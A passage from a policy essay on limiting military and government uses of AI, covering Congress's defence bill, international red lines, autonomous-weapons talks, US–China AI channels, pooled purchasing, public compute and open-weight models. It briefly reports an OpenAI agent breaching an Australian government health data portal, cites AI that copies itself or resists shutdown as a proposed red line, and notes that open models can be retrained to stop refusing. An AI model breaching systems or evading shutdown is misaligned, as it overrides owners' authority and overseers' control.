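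Military officers may worry that a fixed rule will stop them from responding to an unexpected threat. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. Waivers can also preserve some flexibility. The directive allows the deputy defense secretary to waive its reviews for an "urgent military need", and Congress now requires notice within 30 days. It is unclear whether the deputy secretary would keep this power under Section 1647. A waiver for a named weapon, with a reason and an end date, would be better than the section's general exception for crises and wars, because Congress would know what the department had deployed.

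Companies will also try to influence the text. Field describes the House as more favourable to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, although she is writing about defence purchasing in general. The Senate committee marks up its bill in closed sessions, so the public can't easily tell who asked for an exception. Small differences in wording can change which weapons a law covers. The committee defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets by itself, while a separate bill before the U.S. Congress covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The second definition could include a weapon that finds its own targets but waits for a person to fire. Lobbying is a good reason to publish drafts and record votes on exceptions, but contracts are no less open to influence, because companies negotiate them directly with officials and most of the terms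 stay secret.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January. Reed, one of the main drafters of this year's language, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he will probably decide what goes into next year's draft. If Congress drops Section 1647 from the current bill, he can bring it back with a clearer surveillance clause.

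Democrats still can't legislate alone. They need 60 votes to end debate on most Senate bills, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump could therefore block a separate law against autonomous weapons or data purchases fairly easily. The annual defence bill gives Democrats a better chance, because a president who vetoes it also rejects military programmes he wants. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

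AI will also compete with other priorities. Incoming Democratic leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia, data centres and Elon Musk's companies, among others. Some future committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. In July, Warren could only ask Hegseth for the eight May agreements, but from January a committee could subpoena them. The administration might resist or insist on keeping parts classified. Even so, members with the right clearances could compare the contracts and find out whether OpenAI's clause on purchased data is still in force.

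## International limits and shared capacity

Congress can limit what the Pentagon does with AI, but other governments cannot count on Congress to protect their people. They can improve their position by pressing the leading states and companies to accept international rules, or by building enough capacity of their own that losing a foreign supplier would hurt them less. The leading states would have to consent to any rules that restrict them. Building capacity mainly takes money, although much of the equipment comes from those same states.

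International bans and shared capacity also address different imbalances of power. A government can coerce a developer, a developer can withhold something a government depends on, and the leading states and developers can decide questions for everyone else. Bans address the first and third imbalances because they prohibit some uses regardless of who requests them. Shared capacity mostly helps states that depend on foreign developers.

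### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil society organisations, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer have also signed, though their signatures don't commit their employers.

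The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. Leaving the choice of red lines open made it easier to collect signatures, but it left the hardest arguments for the negotiations.

The organisers want a treaty, national regulators that license and audit developers, and an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could check limits on training frontier models fairly well, because training one requires a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A ban on mass surveillance would be much harder to verify, since the evidence would be in classified logs that even the developer can't see.

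The arms treaties that the campaign cites as proof that rivals can cooperate had very different results. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large, secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

Progress on international red lines has been slow. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse the first ones at the New Delhi summit and define a full set at a UN meeting in July, but neither meeting produced any. Participants at the organisers' six workshops, held in five countries, repeatedly raised the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. That list omits mass surveillance, one of Anthropic's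 two red lines. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation against mass surveillance in 2021. China, one of those members, continued to use AI to monitor its population, and the United States was not a member at the time.

By September 2026 the organisers had a more specific priority, recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they urged governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. They also asked for an independent authority to enforce safety rules and for auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for red lines and independent verification earlier that month, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But with three months left before their original deadline for an agreement, the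 organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations.

A treaty with real inspections would reduce the leading states' power over everyone else. As with national audits, its effect on companies would depend on whether the regulator was independent of the officials who buy AI.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

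Negotiators made some progress on autonomous weapons in 2026. Government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the convention's members start formal talks on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

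The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". It is progress after years of discussion, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. States may now have no text until late 2028, and any of them could still prevent it from becoming binding.

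The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would cover weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so it probably would not cover Claude's reported work in Maven, which was to suggest targets to humans. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that since 2023 governments have paid more attention to military AI beyond autonomous weapons, including in the Security Council.

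Verifying that a drone needs human approval to fire would be difficult because this depends on its software, and inspectors could not tell by looking at the hardware. Records of who approved each strike would help after an attack, but the state that carried it out would have to provide them.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek account of the conference, reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s and produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the Pentagon, but member states could stop their own companies from supplying parts. Member states might also leave when they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear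 Russia.

### The UN dialogue and the US–China channel

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has far less power than the weapons talks, though it has far more participants. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement identified by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia: AI's promise for development, the divide in computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for cooperation. No state committed to any specific action, so there is nothing to verify.

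More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so the Dialogue gives countries outside the leading group some influence over the agenda. But Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue has no legal authority, that the United States was absent, and that participants hardly discussed warfare or domestic surveillance. They want the Dialogue to help governments with tools such as procurement standards and disclosure requirements. This is its most promising use, because a health ministry could copy good contract terms without waiting for the United States or China to agree. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

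In September 2026 the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical apart from the White House's new name for AI.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that for the planned channel to work, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

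Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and leave every strike in it to machines. Only Bessent has described this agreement. The Chinese summary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promises greater cooperation on AI in general.

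The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit every country, but it does not reduce any of the three imbalances. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Yet Australia is not part of these talks, and the arrangement gives it no right to learn what the two governments tell each other.

### Why the leading states resist binding terms

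The US government objects on principle to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

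A different president would still have reasons to hesitate. States that have frontier AI would give up the most under a limit on it, while countries without a frontier developer would give up little. The leading states also have a good alternative to an agreement, which is to go on developing AI without one. China has been more supportive of a UN role, but it risks little by this while the United States blocks binding terms. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, China has little reason to agree to a freeze.

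Distrust makes this worse. Suppose that mutual restraint would be worth 1 to a state, while keeping the rules as its rival secretly broke them would cost it 4, both compared with having no agreement. If p is the chance that the rival complies, the state should sign only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which means that p must be above 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why verification matters so much. Inspections can raise p, but they may also reveal military secrets and model designs, which the leading states see as a cost in itself.

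Rules are easiest to agree on when they forbid something neither side wants. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The promise is valuable, but neither had shown any desire to give AI that control. The Pentagon and Anthropic had much more trouble agreeing on the bulk analysis of purchased data, which an intelligence agency might want.

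### Outside assessors for government demands

Companies could submit to outside checks without waiting for a treaty. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. A few years earlier, Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities account details that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao. GNI's members promise to protect privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship, for example by interpreting demands narrowly and challenging those that appear unlawful.

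Every few years an outside assessor examines each company's policies and a sample of real cases. GNI's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles. In the 2018–19 round all 11 companies passed. The assessors' recommendations may have improved the companies' practices, but because every company passed, the results don't help outsiders decide which ones to trust.

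Secrecy is a more serious limit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, because the law stopped member companies from discussing secret government demands even within the group. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016, complaining that GNI's standards were too weak.

A company that follows the principles may also fail to protect anyone. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company and GNI member, sold its business in Myanmar in 2022 after the military government pressed it to switch on surveillance equipment. Campaigners warned that the sale would give an army-linked buyer access to customers' records.

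Developers could still adapt this approach. Each would keep its own red lines, and assessors would check how it had responded when a government asked it to drop one. The legal risk would be smaller than with a joint red line because competitors would not be agreeing to refuse a customer. Security-cleared assessors could have compared Anthropic's February offer with the Pentagon's, which the public knows mainly through unnamed sources. This would give a company some protection if a government misrepresented the company's refusal. But the government would decide who got a clearance, and the assessors would check the company's conduct, not how the government used the AI model.

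### Middle powers and pooled purchasing

Middle powers are states with diplomatic and economic weight but without the leading AI companies or chips. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed it at launch, and AI Safety Connect reported more than 27 within days. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original backers.

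The call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. Its supporters could agree on common standards, but most frontier developers are in countries that did not sign, so independent evaluators would need those companies' cooperation. The coalition has some leverage through access to markets, because the European Commission's president signed and the EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in Europe.

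The coalition may also have leverage through the Netherlands, another signatory, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, so a threat to withhold its machines would invite a painful American response. The signatories also disagree about a lot. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates alongside Ireland and Iceland, and these governments would struggle to agree on a ban on mass surveillance.

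Governments could buy AI together, which would be less ambitious and probably easier. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines through a common fund since the late 1970s, at better prices than small states could negotiate alone. If 20 governments each spent $100 million a year on AI, the $2 billion total would equal about 2.5% of Anthropic's October run rate. A customer of that size would matter to a developer, though the developer could survive without it.

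The pool could ask for a year's notice before a model is withdrawn, the right to run its own tests, and prompt reports of serious errors. Its staff could verify most of this through testing and ordinary contract audits. The members would have to agree on one set of requirements, and at least one developer would have to accept them. Such a contract would reduce developers' power over the states that buy from them, but it could not override an American export control like the one in June.

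### Public compute and national models

A state that owns enough computing capacity does not have to rent it from a foreign cloud provider. In 2025 the EU announced €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Canada has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars to computing for AI, and India has committed about $1.25 billion to a programme that includes subsidised chips and national models.

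These sums are large for public research but small for this industry. The purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic alone must pay in the year to September 2027 come to about three times the EU's whole plan. A middle power that tried to match the frontier would probably spend heavily and still fall behind.

A national model can be worthwhile without matching the best commercial models. In 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on more than 1,000 languages. It is less capable than the best commercial models, but anyone, including a government, can examine its documented training data, and no company can withdraw it. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the models it buys.

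Switzerland still relied on foreign hardware to train Apertus, using chips from Nvidia, an American company. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres abroad. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud provider can send chips to its data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian public body can buy them. Brazil, which helped lead the call for a weapons treaty, now needs American permission to expand its own computing.

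Cloud services create a similar dependence. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court, but the court decided to move to a European alternative.

Public compute needs approval from its funders and, in practice, from the state that controls the chips. Auditors can verify the number of chips and who uses them. Public compute reduces dependence on foreign developers, but it also gives the government that owns it a tool that no outside supplier can withhold. Without legal limits, a public model could make domestic surveillance easier.

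### Open weights as an outside option

Few governments need to train a model from scratch, because they can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, down from roughly a year in its 2024 study. The newer estimate is now a year old, and the gap changes with each major release. The true gap may also be wider than estimated, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests and sometimes release their strongest models only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

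A lag of even a year would not matter much for many government tasks, such as translating letters or summarising applications. It might matter more for a cyber defence agency, because an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the agency's model misses.

Using an open-weight model requires agreement only from the developer that publishes it. The customer's copy keeps working after a cut-off, but getting new versions still depends on companies publishing them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous". An American ally that built its public services on one could face pressure from Washington, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next version.

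Releasing a model's weights openly also removes most of the developer's power to enforce a red line. Once someone has the weights, the developer cannot see their requests, suspend their account or update the filters. It can write restrictions into the licence, but a military can ignore them, and engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, although Meta's terms forbade this. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not withdraw the model.

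Open weights reduce developers' power relative to every government, including the most powerful ones. An open-weight model that protects Kenya from an American cut-off would also help the Pentagon bypass a company like Anthropic.

### If a supplier disappeared tomorrow

In an invented example, Spain's public administration relies on one American developer's closed model. About 200,000 officials use it through an American cloud provider to translate documents, draft letters and write software. The US government then requires a licence for all foreign access, and the developer shuts the service down.

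| Measure already in place | What Spain could do in the first weeks | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use an older model or a rival's, if the order allows it | An alternative if the order covers all American models |
| Global red lines or a weapons treaty | Nothing new, since these restrict uses | Any right to supply |
| UN dialogue | Raise the matter at the next session | A body that can order a remedy |
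| US–China channel | Nothing, since Spain is not a party | Any say in the talks |
| International testing body | Get a quick safety assessment of a substitute | The substitute itself |
| GNI-style assessors | Learn later whether the developer applied the order narrowly | Access in the meantime |
| Pooled purchasing | Move to a second supplier at prices already agreed | Protection if both suppliers are American |
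| Public compute | Run any model it has a copy of | A good model, and a secure source of new chips |
| National model | Keep simple work in Spanish going | Strong coding and cyber abilities |
| Open-weight model | Restore most routine work, if it has computers to run it | Frontier performance and guaranteed updates |

The measures at the bottom of the table work much better together. An open model is little use if the only available computers belong to an American cloud provider that the same order covers, and a public data centre needs a good model to be useful.

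Spain already has some of this capacity. It trained its publicly funded ALIA models on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona with 4,480 Nvidia H100 chips that it shares with researchers from other European countries. By a rough calculation, an emergency AI service for officials would need about a sixth of those chips. If 200,000 officials each make 20 requests a day and each answer is about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the model has to produce 4 billion tokens a day. Over an eight-hour working day, that is about 139,000 tokens per second, or 278,000 if demand doubles at busy times. If a server with eight chips produces 3,000 tokens per second, meeting that peak would take 93 servers with 744 chips.

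At an assumed $400,000 per server, buying that capacity separately would cost about $37 million, before electricity and staff. This is far cheaper than training a frontier model and well within a middle power's budget. But Spain would have to buy the servers before the cut-off, while it could still get the chips. It would also have to rebuild and test its software on the open model in advance. Otherwise officials would have a working model within weeks but might wait months for the services built around the old one. The servers would keep running after a cut-off, but Spain would need foreign chips to replace them when they wore out.
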